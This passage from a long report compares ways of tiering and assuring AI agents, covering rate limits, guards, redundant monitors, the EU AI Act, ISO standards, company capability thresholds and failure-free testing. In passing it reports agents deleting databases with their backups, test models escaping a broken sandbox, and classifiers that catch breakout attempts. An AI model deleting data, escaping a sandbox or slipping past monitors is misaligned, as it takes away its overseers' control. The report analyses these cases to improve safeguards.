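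Limits on spending or speed cap the harm that builds up while people respond. The greatest possible loss is the permitted rate multiplied by the time people take to intervene. If an agent may delete ten files a minute and its overseer takes half an hour to intervene, it can delete at most 300 files, compared with 48,000 without the limit. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, since 1,000 copies that may each spend £100 a day can spend £100,000 a day in total.

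The account that took in Knight's unwanted trades had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control. By the time the orders stopped, the firm held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so at an even pace the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Even an automatic stop at $20 million, set higher to avoid interrupting normal business, would have acted after about eight seconds. Knight would have lost about $1.4 million by then if losses had grown in proportion to the position.

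Delays give overseers more time. A company can measure how long its staff take to deal with alerts, including at night and during meetings, and hold each risky action for longer than 99 per cent of those times. In the price-list example, holding the list for another half hour would let the engineer withdraw it even after a meeting. But a delay helps only if someone checks the queue. Holding the police tip for a week would not have helped, because Anthropic took more than ten weeks to notice it.

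Making an action reversible further extends the time overseers have to intervene. A deleted file, for example, can stay in a recycling folder for a month. But at PocketOS the backups were lost along with the database, and in the case Antipov describes, the backups restored only part of the data. A backup offers little protection against an agent that can delete it. Backups also cannot undo actions such as sending an email or publishing private records. Where recovery works, an assessor can use it to justify a lower severity class or a better controllability class, but not both.

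An independent stop cancels the agent's credentials or cuts its connection, so it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. It should also leave the affected systems in a safe state, because an agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies. Knight still had billions of dollars of positions to sell off after its orders stopped.

If harm takes only seconds, software has to trigger the stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then investigate without time pressure. But a classifier can miss things. The one that Anthropic compared with human testers in Claude Code blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, just short of the C2 threshold.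 That cuts the number getting through about ninefold, close to the tenfold reduction that process engineers usually credit to an operator answering an alarm.

### Simple guards

A guard is a separate component that checks what another component is about to do and blocks anything outside set bounds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for relying on guards because engineers can't yet justify enough confidence in the AI itself. Failures in critical systems must be so rare that testing alone can't establish their rate, so engineers also need to understand thoroughly how the design works. A trained model is too opaque for that. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore surround the model with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured, so that the safety of the whole depends only on weak assumptions about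 the model.

They contrast this with an approach that seeks assurance for the model itself, through careful training, fine-tuning and internal safeguards. Engineers can mix the two approaches, depending on how much assurance "credit" they take for the AI parts. There is a strong case for taking little credit where a failure would be irreversible.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that "rarely" might mean no more than once in a million demands. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, by the formula for driver tests. A company could run that many automated tests of a rule such as "reject any refund above £200", but not that many drills with a human overseer. The rule is also short enough for an engineer to check its code line by line.

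Guards are difficult to build because they have to recognise dangerous actions. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs AI to see the other vehicles. They propose layers, in which guards that use AI have simpler guards of their own, ending with conventional ones. Office agents raise the same problem. Simple software can compare a payment with a limit and a list of suppliers, but it can't tell whether a witness statement is true. It could have blocked the police tip only with a cruder rule, such as a ban on submitting forms to sites outside an approved list, which would also have blocked many harmless forms.

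Simple guards often have crude rules. If a guard gets in the way too often, people will loosen it, as many Claude Code users did when they let nearly all commands run without asking. A company that claims credit for a guard should therefore record who changed its limits and why.

### Splitting a requirement between independent parts

Under ASIL decomposition, ISO 26262's rule for splitting a requirement between redundant parts, engineers can combine an unproven part with a well-proven one if the two are sufficiently independent.

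| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0 and A through D count as 1 through 4, the levels in each split add up to the original level. The parts together must still meet the original target for random hardware failures.

Suppose the requirement that no patient receives more than the maximum safe dose from the hospital's dosing agent is rated ASIL D. The hospital could develop a separate dose checker to ASIL D and the model under ordinary quality management (QM). The checker would compare each dose with a table of maximums and the patient's weight. This split is easier to defend than developing both the agent and the checker to ASIL B. The second option would require the hospital to show that a language model meets ASIL B, and the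 car industry's guidance on AI does not yet distinguish what each level requires of a model.

This split covers only the requirement that the checker can enforce by itself. A dose within the maximum may still be for the wrong drug, so the hospital needs another safeguard against that hazard or has to show that the model avoids it. A pharmacist can't be one of the two parts, because the rule divides a requirement between technical parts and ISO 26262 already accounts for people's reactions in the controllability rating.

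Everything depends on independence. Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action once in 10,000. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects both, the combined rate is:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

That is about once in 900, or 11 times as often. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause alone would make all three fail once in 1,000.

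Two monitors built on the same model share its blind spots, and a misleading document can cause both to err if they both read it. Different models may have learned the same mistake from similar data. A human reviewer can also miss the same things as an automated check. In Anthropic's Claude Code test, adding human approval to the classifier would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110.

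Some shared causes of failure lie outside the parts that fail. Knight's seven correctly updated servers were unaffected until engineers made the same change to all of them. In the four security incidents, Anthropic ran the models without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests, and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. One configuration error broke the sandbox by connecting the models to the real internet, and the safeguards that might have limited the damage were off because everyone assumed the sandbox would hold.

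### Evidence for giving credit

Srivastava proposes crediting a safeguard only when tests show that it works under realistic failure. Nobody has yet validated this specification in practice, but process engineers already apply much the same principle to operators. Each kind of control needs a different test.

| Control | Evidence that would justify credit | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Testers use the agent's own credentials to attempt each prohibited action, and the system refuses | A forgotten key in a file that the agent can read |
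| Spending and rate limits | Many copies try to exceed the limit at once, and the total stays below it | An agent account with the power to raise the limit |
| Delayed actions | Staff find planted errors before release, including at night | A queue that staff approve in bulk |
| Reversible actions | Staff restore a complete system from backup within a set time | Backups under the same account as the original data |
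| Independent stop | Unannounced drills measure the time until the agent's last action | A stop that runs on the same server as the agent |
| Simple guard | Engineers verify the rule and test it with the agent behaving as badly as possible | A guard that relies on the agent's description of its own action |

Permissions, limits and simple guards deserve the most credit, because a company can test them thousands of times without waiting for a person to react. Delays and reversible actions still depend on someone noticing the problem. Process plants usually credit operators with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and the same limit is sensible here unless tests with planted errors show that staff do better. A company can credit an AI monitor based on its measured success rate, but should not multiply that rate by a second monitor's without testing both on the same failures. An overseer with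 a stop button should get no credit for preventing harm that is complete within seconds.

As with a driverless lorry's fallback, these controls should not lower the assurance level they have to meet. Srivastava classifies a system by the consequences it could have without its controls. If the hospital keeps the overdose at ASIL D, the checker has to meet ASIL D, and the hospital saves work because it doesn't have to prove that the model meets it too.

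## Tiers in AI law, technical standards and company safety frameworks

A hospital that rated its dosing agent on a table like the one used for cars would still have to fit the agent into tiers set by others. European law ranks AI systems mainly by their purpose. Engineering standards rank the jobs that AI does inside a machine, and the largest AI developers rank their own models by how dangerous the models' abilities could be. These schemes differ on whether human supervision should lower the tier.

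### The EU AI Act's risk categories

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Teichmann describes its four categories in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*.

| Category | Examples | What the law demands |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, systems that exploit vulnerable people | A ban |
| High risk | Exam grading, CV screening, credit scoring, control of power and water supplies | Extensive requirements before and after the system goes on sale |
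| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | Nothing beyond other laws |

According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an official copy of the Act's classification rules, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product rule covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to check that product. The hospital's dosing agent would probably fall under this rule. The other rule covers uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure.

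Lawmakers considered severity when they wrote the list, but nobody rates it again for each system. Exposure doesn't affect a system's classification either, so a CV-screening tool for a firm that hires ten people a year is in the same category as one that screens a million applicants. A developer therefore can't lower the category by dividing situations more finely, as an analyst can with ISO 26262. The drawback is that the high-risk category has no levels, so a tool that grades exams faces the same set of requirements as one that helps run a power grid.

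That list covers human oversight, risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025).

Most of this does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. A system already in service by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An AI system bought in 2027 and never significantly redesigned could therefore screen job applicants for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

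The same amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its provider, the company that develops it or puts it on the market, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI meant solely for convenience or better performance does not become a safety component merely by being inside a regulated product.

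### Human reviewers and the high-risk category

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, address controllability credit almost directly. Human involvement has no effect on whether a system's use is on the list of high-risk uses, they explain, because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. A provider also can't reclassify a system as low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Instead, human oversight is one of the law's requirements for systems already classified as high-risk.

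Controllability does matter when the Commission considers changing the list. One criterion, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, is how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. Another, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse, and outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. The Commission therefore considers human intervention for a whole class of uses, but companies cannot claim credit for their own reviewers. This is sensible given how poorly reviewers perform in many tests, although it also denies credit to companies that have proved their reviewers effective.

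### The exemption for minor tasks

A system whose use is listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence a decision and meets one of four conditions. The Commission's draft guidelines give examples of what would and would not qualify.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
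| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different conclusion |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit decisions with earlier ones | Proposing the outcome of a live case |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on the case |

Unlike controllability credit, the exemption depends on how little the system contributes rather than how well a person corrects it. A system that recommends refusing a benefit is still high-risk even if an experienced official makes every final decision. Research on automation bias supports this rule.

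A preparatory tool can still do harm. If a search system regularly leaves out a rule that favours applicants, the official may refuse people who are entitled to benefits, even though the system has not evaluated anyone. The draft guidelines accept that some risk may remain in exempt systems and do not require a separate assessment of it, but they interpret all four conditions narrowly.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning, register the system and show the documentation to the authorities on request. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept these duties. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work from personal data, can never use the exemption.

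The European Commission treats several AI components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision, so dividing a system into small pieces doesn't keep it out of the high-risk category. The Commission explicitly applies this to agents. If one agent sorts job applications, a second summarises them and a third ranks the candidates, all three belong to a high-risk system, even though sorting alone might have been exempt.

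### What the law expects of an overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's rules on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
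- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override it; and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

The list covers nearly every step in the argument for controllability credit, but it doesn't set a success rate for any of them. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak condition, because a person can know about the tendency and still approve the wrong output. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and describe both in its documentation without measuring how many errors the staff catch. If its reviewers missed as much as the Claude Code testers did, nobody could tell from the documentation alone.

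The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, border control and asylum. Two people can still easily make the same mistake if both compare a blurred photograph with the same lookalike.

Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. A provider therefore can't justify poor training data by saying that a person checks the results. This is close to the rule that a fallback should count towards meeting the required level but should not lower that level.

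### How much risk may remain

Unlike integrity levels in industrial plant, the AI Act sets no permitted failure rates, so providers and regulators have to decide how much risk is acceptable once all the safeguards are in place.

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because it ignored cost and gave providers no principled point at which to stop. They expected companies to stop somewhere anyway and invent a justification. The phrase came from Europe's medical device rules, but the draft omitted their condition that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which required providers to do what was reasonable and allowed them to weigh costs and benefits.

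The final text combines elements of both positions. Article 9(5), as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". But Article 9(3), as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the duty to risks that design, development or technical information can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate.

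Teichmann reads the result as the principle that British safety engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a provider of CV-screening software could reduce wrongful rejections from 20 to 19 per 1,000 applicants by spending €5 million. Read literally, Article 9(5) requires this improvement because it is technically feasible. On Teichmann's reading, whether the provider must make it depends on how many people apply and how much a wrongful rejection harms them.

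Teichmann's reading is more workable, but the text does not clearly support it, because "technically feasible" does not refer to cost and the word "reasonably" appears in a different paragraph. Until a court or a standard settles the question, two companies could meet the same tier's requirements with very different amounts of remaining risk.

Standards may not settle this soon. European bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists one in its Official Journal, companies that follow it can presume that they comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out by then, and that the rest were still in development after two missed deadlines.

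### Usage levels and technology classes

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, available since January 2024, is a separate guide for engineers who want to put AI inside a safety system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it in full. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report proposes an example classification with two scales, one of which describes the AI's role.

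| Usage level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works within a safety-related system and can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system without making automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a function that can't make automated decisions |
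| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and can't affect it, because engineers have isolated it |

The other scale describes how well engineers know how to assure the technology. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. One system can contain components from several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

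At usage level D, engineers can apply existing standards whatever the class. At every other level, they can apply existing standards to Class I technology, Class II needs additional requirements, and there is no known way to reduce the risk of Class III sufficiently. At these other levels, the AI must also have finished learning before it goes into service.

Engineers using the scheme have already used IEC 61508 or a related standard to decide how much risk reduction they need, so the scheme does not rate severity, exposure or controllability. Unlike those ratings, it accounts for technology for which no amount of extra work is known to be enough. A tiering scheme that only adds tests as the stakes rise implies that any system could pass if its developer worked hard enough.

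The hospital's dosing agent shows how much the level depends on the design around the AI. If a conventional dose checker enforces the maximum dose, the agent is outside that safety function. But an agent that proposes many overdoses makes the checker act more often. The report gives a change in this demand rate as its example of an indirect effect, which means level C. A language model is probably not Class I, and if it is Class III, the table has no solution for level C. The hospital could argue for level D if it designed the checker on the assumption that any proposed dose might be wrong and prevented the agent from altering the checker.

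The report treats human supervision more sceptically than the car industry's table does. It allows a person to approve a system's decisions or intervene in critical situations, and suggests showing that person a simulation of each choice's consequences. But it warns that a person in the loop sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver can't see the ice on the road, doesn't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

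ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification, so it can set requirements, whereas a technical report can only inform. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The change from report to specification matters more than any adjustment to the classes, because a customer or regulator can require a supplier to conform to a specification.

### Grading AI methods by integrity level

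ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 for AI in road vehicles, has no tiers of its own. Engineers assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) under ISO 26262 and apply the resulting requirement to the AI component. The ASIL takes controllability into account, so a perception model may face a lower requirement because engineers assumed that the driver would brake. This assumption currently affects the AI work less than it might, because the recommended AI methods do not vary with the ASIL.

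*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes starting with the integrity level that an existing standard assigns and adjusting it for the complexity of the AI's task. Complexity depends on how varied the inputs are and how much the output can vary for a given input. The resulting "AI-SIL" determines which development and verification methods the team should use. For example, reading a dial of known design and choosing a path through a crowded junction might have the same integrity level under IEC 61508, but the second task would get a higher AI-SIL.

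The proposal accounts for how hard a failure is to rule out, which can vary greatly among equally dangerous failures. It suits components with a defined task better than general-purpose agents, whose inputs and outputs are so varied that almost every use would get the highest complexity rating. ISO/PAS 8800, published the following year, did not adopt this kind of grading.

### Aviation and medicine

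The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranks AI by how it shares authority with people. In its 2024 guidance for machine learning, Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by highlighting other aircraft on a display or suggesting a route. At Level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI may carry out some decisions itself. Level 3 systems decide and act on their own, either with a person able to override them (3A) or without (3B). The guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2.

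Developers have more objectives to meet as the AI gains authority and as its function becomes more critical. Criticality comes from the usual aviation assessment of how bad a failure would be, so a pilot's involvement can reduce the requirements twice. Assuming that the pilot will recover may lower the severity class, as it did for the 737 MAX, and the pilot's authority may also place the AI at a lower level. An assessor should check that the two reductions do not rely on the same expected pilot reaction.

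Medical regulators developed a similar idea before the current generation of AI. In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) sorted software into four categories by the patient's situation and how far the software drives the decision.

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step in care | Software only informs |
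|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

This table, like the ISO 26262 table, follows a sum rule. If each scale runs from 1 to 3, a total of 6 gives category IV, 5 gives III, 4 gives II, and anything less gives I. Leaving the decision to a doctor can therefore lower the category by two, as much as changing the condition from critical to not serious. The table does not account for whether the doctor would notice an error.

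The EU's medical device rules give less weight to a doctor's oversight than the IMDRF scheme does. Software that informs a decision on diagnosis or treatment is in class III, the highest, if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm, even though a doctor makes the decision. A program that suggests doses for critically ill patients could therefore be in the top class in the EU but one step below the top in the IMDRF scheme, which takes into account that a doctor has the final say. The EU rule is safer for suggestions that a doctor can't easily check. The IMDRF approach fits the risk better for suggestions that take seconds to verify, provided that someone has measured how reliably doctors verify them.

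### Capability thresholds at AI companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a framework that ties safeguards to what a model can do. These frameworks are meant to prepare for catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so they largely leave out the ordinary errors that concern car engineers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High capability requires sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

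Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The third version, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of the levels, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used AI Safety Levels modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Since the third version, from February 2026, the policy has relied more on regular risk reports, in which the company makes a case for how much risk its models pose with safeguards in place.

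A capability threshold measures how severe the harm could be if someone misused the model or the model itself acted dangerously. It doesn't account for how often dangerous situations arise or whether an employee supervises the model. A strong model therefore has the same capability tier whether it only suggests recipes or has access to a hospital's prescriptions. Tiers based on use would separate these two deployments. They would also put a weak, old model that sets drug doses in a high tier, even though it could not help anyone build a weapon and would cross no company's threshold.

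Tiers based on intended use and tiers based on capability cover different dangers. If someone steals a model or bypasses its restrictions with prompts, its intended use no longer limits the harm, and only its capability does. But many harmful failures, such as deleting a database with a single command, require no unusual capability. The AI Act ranks systems by use and general-purpose models by capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, because computation is easier to measure than capability.

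A low risk rating based on limited capability also does not stay valid for long. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

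In terms of the car scale, METR accepted that severity was limited for the time being and gave little credit for control. A car's severity rating holds for the life of the design, but a new AI model may arrive within months and be able to do what its predecessor could not. A developer that relies on evidence of inability must therefore renew it for each new model and have working safeguards ready before the evidence expires.

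According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals in the US Congress would let the federal government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### Autonomy levels for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the agent's work, while an observer can only watch it or stop it. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can give a very capable model little freedom. MIL-STD-882E has similar control categories, but combines them with severity to set the amount of safety work.

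Autonomy alone is a poor guide to how much assurance an agent needs, since a fully autonomous recipe agent endangers almost nobody. The levels also describe the role a designer assigns the user, which may differ from what the user does. For example, someone who approves each of an agent's commands is formally an approver, but after 50 prompts may check them hardly more carefully than an observer would.

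Government guidance has so far concentrated on limiting what agents can do. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency consulted on guidance for securing agents in October 2025, and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access from the start and to require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias. The advice is voluntary and sets no tiers, but it focuses human review on a few important decisions, where people are more likely to notice a mistake.

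### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it ranks | Severity, exposure and controllability | Does a person in the process lower the tier? | What the tier demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (AI systems) | Intended use or product | Lawmakers consider all three for the list of uses, but nobody rates them for each system | No, though systems that do only minor tasks may be exempt | At high risk: risk management, documentation, human oversight and other requirements |
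| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | The AI's role in a safety function, and how well engineers can assure the technology | None directly, since another standard sets the risk reduction needed | Removing automated decisions changes the usage level, but a supervisor may not reduce risk enough | Existing standards, extra methods, or no known solution |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Nothing of its own; it uses the ASIL | All three, through ISO 26262 | Yes, through the controllability rating | AI methods that do not yet vary with the ASIL |
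| Diemert and colleagues' AI-SIL | Integrity level and complexity of the task | Whichever the original standard uses | Only if the original standard allows it | Stricter development and verification methods |
| EASA | Authority shared between person and AI, and criticality | Severity, with controllability partly reflected in authority | Yes, if the person keeps more authority | More objectives as authority and criticality rise |
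| IMDRF | The patient's situation and the software's role in the decision | Severity, with controllability partly reflected in the role | Yes, by up to two categories | Whatever each national regulator decides |
| EU medical device rules (software that informs decisions) | The harm a decision could cause | Severity | No | An outside body's assessment above the lowest class |
| Company capability thresholds | What a model can do | Severity | No | Stronger security and safeguards, before release or during development |
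| Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels | The user's role | Only the user's intended chance to control the agent | The person's role defines the level | Nothing by itself |

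## The evidence a higher tier should require

A hospital that places its dosing agent in a high tier will pay for more tests, more reviewers and more documents. The expense is worthwhile only if it gives the hospital better grounds for believing the agent is safe. Safety engineers have argued for more than twenty years about whether integrity levels provide such grounds even for conventional software.

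### Rigour and failure rates

Redmill (2000) explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that the software methods in the standards were matched to integrity levels by judgement. A team can follow every method for SIL 3 and still not know whether its software meets the SIL 3 target for dangerous failures.

Redmill repeats Hamilton and Rees's warning that a team required to build a SIL 3 system cannot conclude that it has done so just because it followed the SIL 3 process. The team can conclude only that it followed the process and collected the evidence that goes with it. That raises confidence in the software but usually does not show that it meets the target.

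The target may also address the wrong quality. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that briefly lost power during routine testing and took about an hour to restart and recalibrate. Controllers needed the system to recover quickly as well as fail rarely, and a level based on failure rates doesn't cover recovery.

McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked how much evidence there is that risk varies with the assurance level, and discussed arguing from evidence about the finished product instead of the process used to develop it. *Software SILs*, an article in the newsletter of the SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, finds "no technical basis" for linking recommended techniques to a target failure rate, and adds that any such link can at best hold on average.

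*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) examined the predecessor of today's aviation software standard and found no public figures on defect rates at any of its five levels. The closest data came from Andy German's analysis of a military transport aircraft's software, which found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. This is weak evidence against levels in general, because A and B share nearly all their objectives and an anomaly in the code need not be dangerous. Comparing Level A with Level D would have been much more informative.

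### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the standards can point out that when Daniels wrote, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft on a passenger flight to software failure. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, thought the standard seemed to work, probably because its prescriptions were sound and people followed them diligently, but perhaps also because of the industry's experience, caution and safety culture.

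Pilots deserve some of the credit for aviation safety. Daniels cites a Boeing 777 that pitched out of control after a sensor unit failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. An AI agent that acts without effective supervision can't rely on a human to recover from its failures in this way.

The record also shows the limits of these methods. In most of the computer-related incidents Daniels reviewed, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in some unforeseen situation. Bloomfield and Rushby classify the later 737 MAX crashes as system failures, in which parts interact in ways nobody anticipated. Checking code more rigorously against its requirements would not have corrected Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

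A more theoretical defence comes from Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They argue that extra assurance work makes engineers more confident that the software contains no serious faults at all. If it contains none, it will not fail however long it runs. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is then:

P(no failure in *n* uses) = P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − *f*)ⁿ

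Here *f* is the probability that faulty software fails in any one use. Suppose assessors are 99 per cent confident that an aircraft's software is fault-free, and that if they are wrong it fails once in a million flights. Over 100 million flights, faulty software would almost certainly fail, so the second term falls almost to zero while the first stays at 99 per cent.

This explains how a standard could justify great confidence without anyone measuring a failure rate, but Rushby and colleagues offered it as a theory to test. They suggested, for example, asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. Until someone has good answers, the sizes of the steps between levels remain a matter of opinion. Daniels's practical conclusion applies to both camps. If nobody knows why a standard works, a company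 that drops an objective to save money may drop the one that matters.

### Why the methods fit trained models poorly

Nobody can credibly claim that a large language model is fault-free, so for such a model the formula's first term is zero, leaving only the second. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 uses without a failure, and less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through 100,000.

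The usual ways of building confidence in the first term hardly apply. Aircraft developers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but a trained model has no line that sets, for example, the maximum dose of a drug. Measuring how much of the code has been tested is almost meaningless too. A single prompt runs most of the program that operates a neural network, because what the model has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights rather than branches of code.

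Reviewers can't infer much from nearby cases either. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by US Department of Defense staff, points out that a small change to an input can change the output drastically, and that typically no formal theory guarantees what a model will do. A model's behaviour can also shift when a developer retrains it or when the inputs it receives change. In a deployed system, someone can alter the behaviour by editing the standing instructions, without touching the model or code.

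Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating a model's errors statistically, by giving the model part of the failure rate that IEC 61508 normally allows for random hardware faults. (The standard marks AI "not recommended" for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above, but they read this as applying to systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault.) The proposal is logical, but the allowed rates are very low. SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so a model that gets half of that and makes one decision a second may make one dangerous error in about 7 billion decisions. The paper's worked example is a simple one, in which objects are sorted into "left" and "right" using a single number.

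ISO/IEC TR 5469 puts models in Class III when no known set of methods is enough to assure them. Requiring more of the same methods for these models at higher tiers would add paperwork but not much confidence. Their assurance therefore has to rely more on testing, even though Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone is enough only for everyday risks.

### What failure-free tests establish

The formula for driver tests also applies to a model. The table shows how many failure-free trials are needed to support each limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, and how many failures that limit would allow if the hospital's agent set 500 doses a day.

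| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below | Wrong doses the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 | 50 a day |
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 5 a day |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 every 2 days |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 20 days |
| About 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 every 5½ years |

About 3,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a wrong dose every other day. The actual rate may be far lower, but the hospital would need ten times as many trials to support each further tenfold improvement. Allowing for one failure would raise the number of trials needed to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700. Srivastava requires companies to fix the acceptable rate before testing, so that they can't choose a limit to fit the results.

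Small tests can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a safeguard, and 1 of 80 does with it. From the raw figures, the safeguard appears to prevent 96 per cent of the harm. The tests support a reduction of only 59 per cent when both rates are taken at the pessimistic end of their ranges.

Failure-free testing justifies more confidence in a system when engineers already have reason to think it has no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system runs for a month without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another month without failure is about even. If engineers were already 95 per cent confident that it had no faults, then after the same month another ten months without failure are likely. Engineers can have that kind of confidence in a short program that checks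 doses, but not in the language model whose output it checks.

### When tests stop being representative

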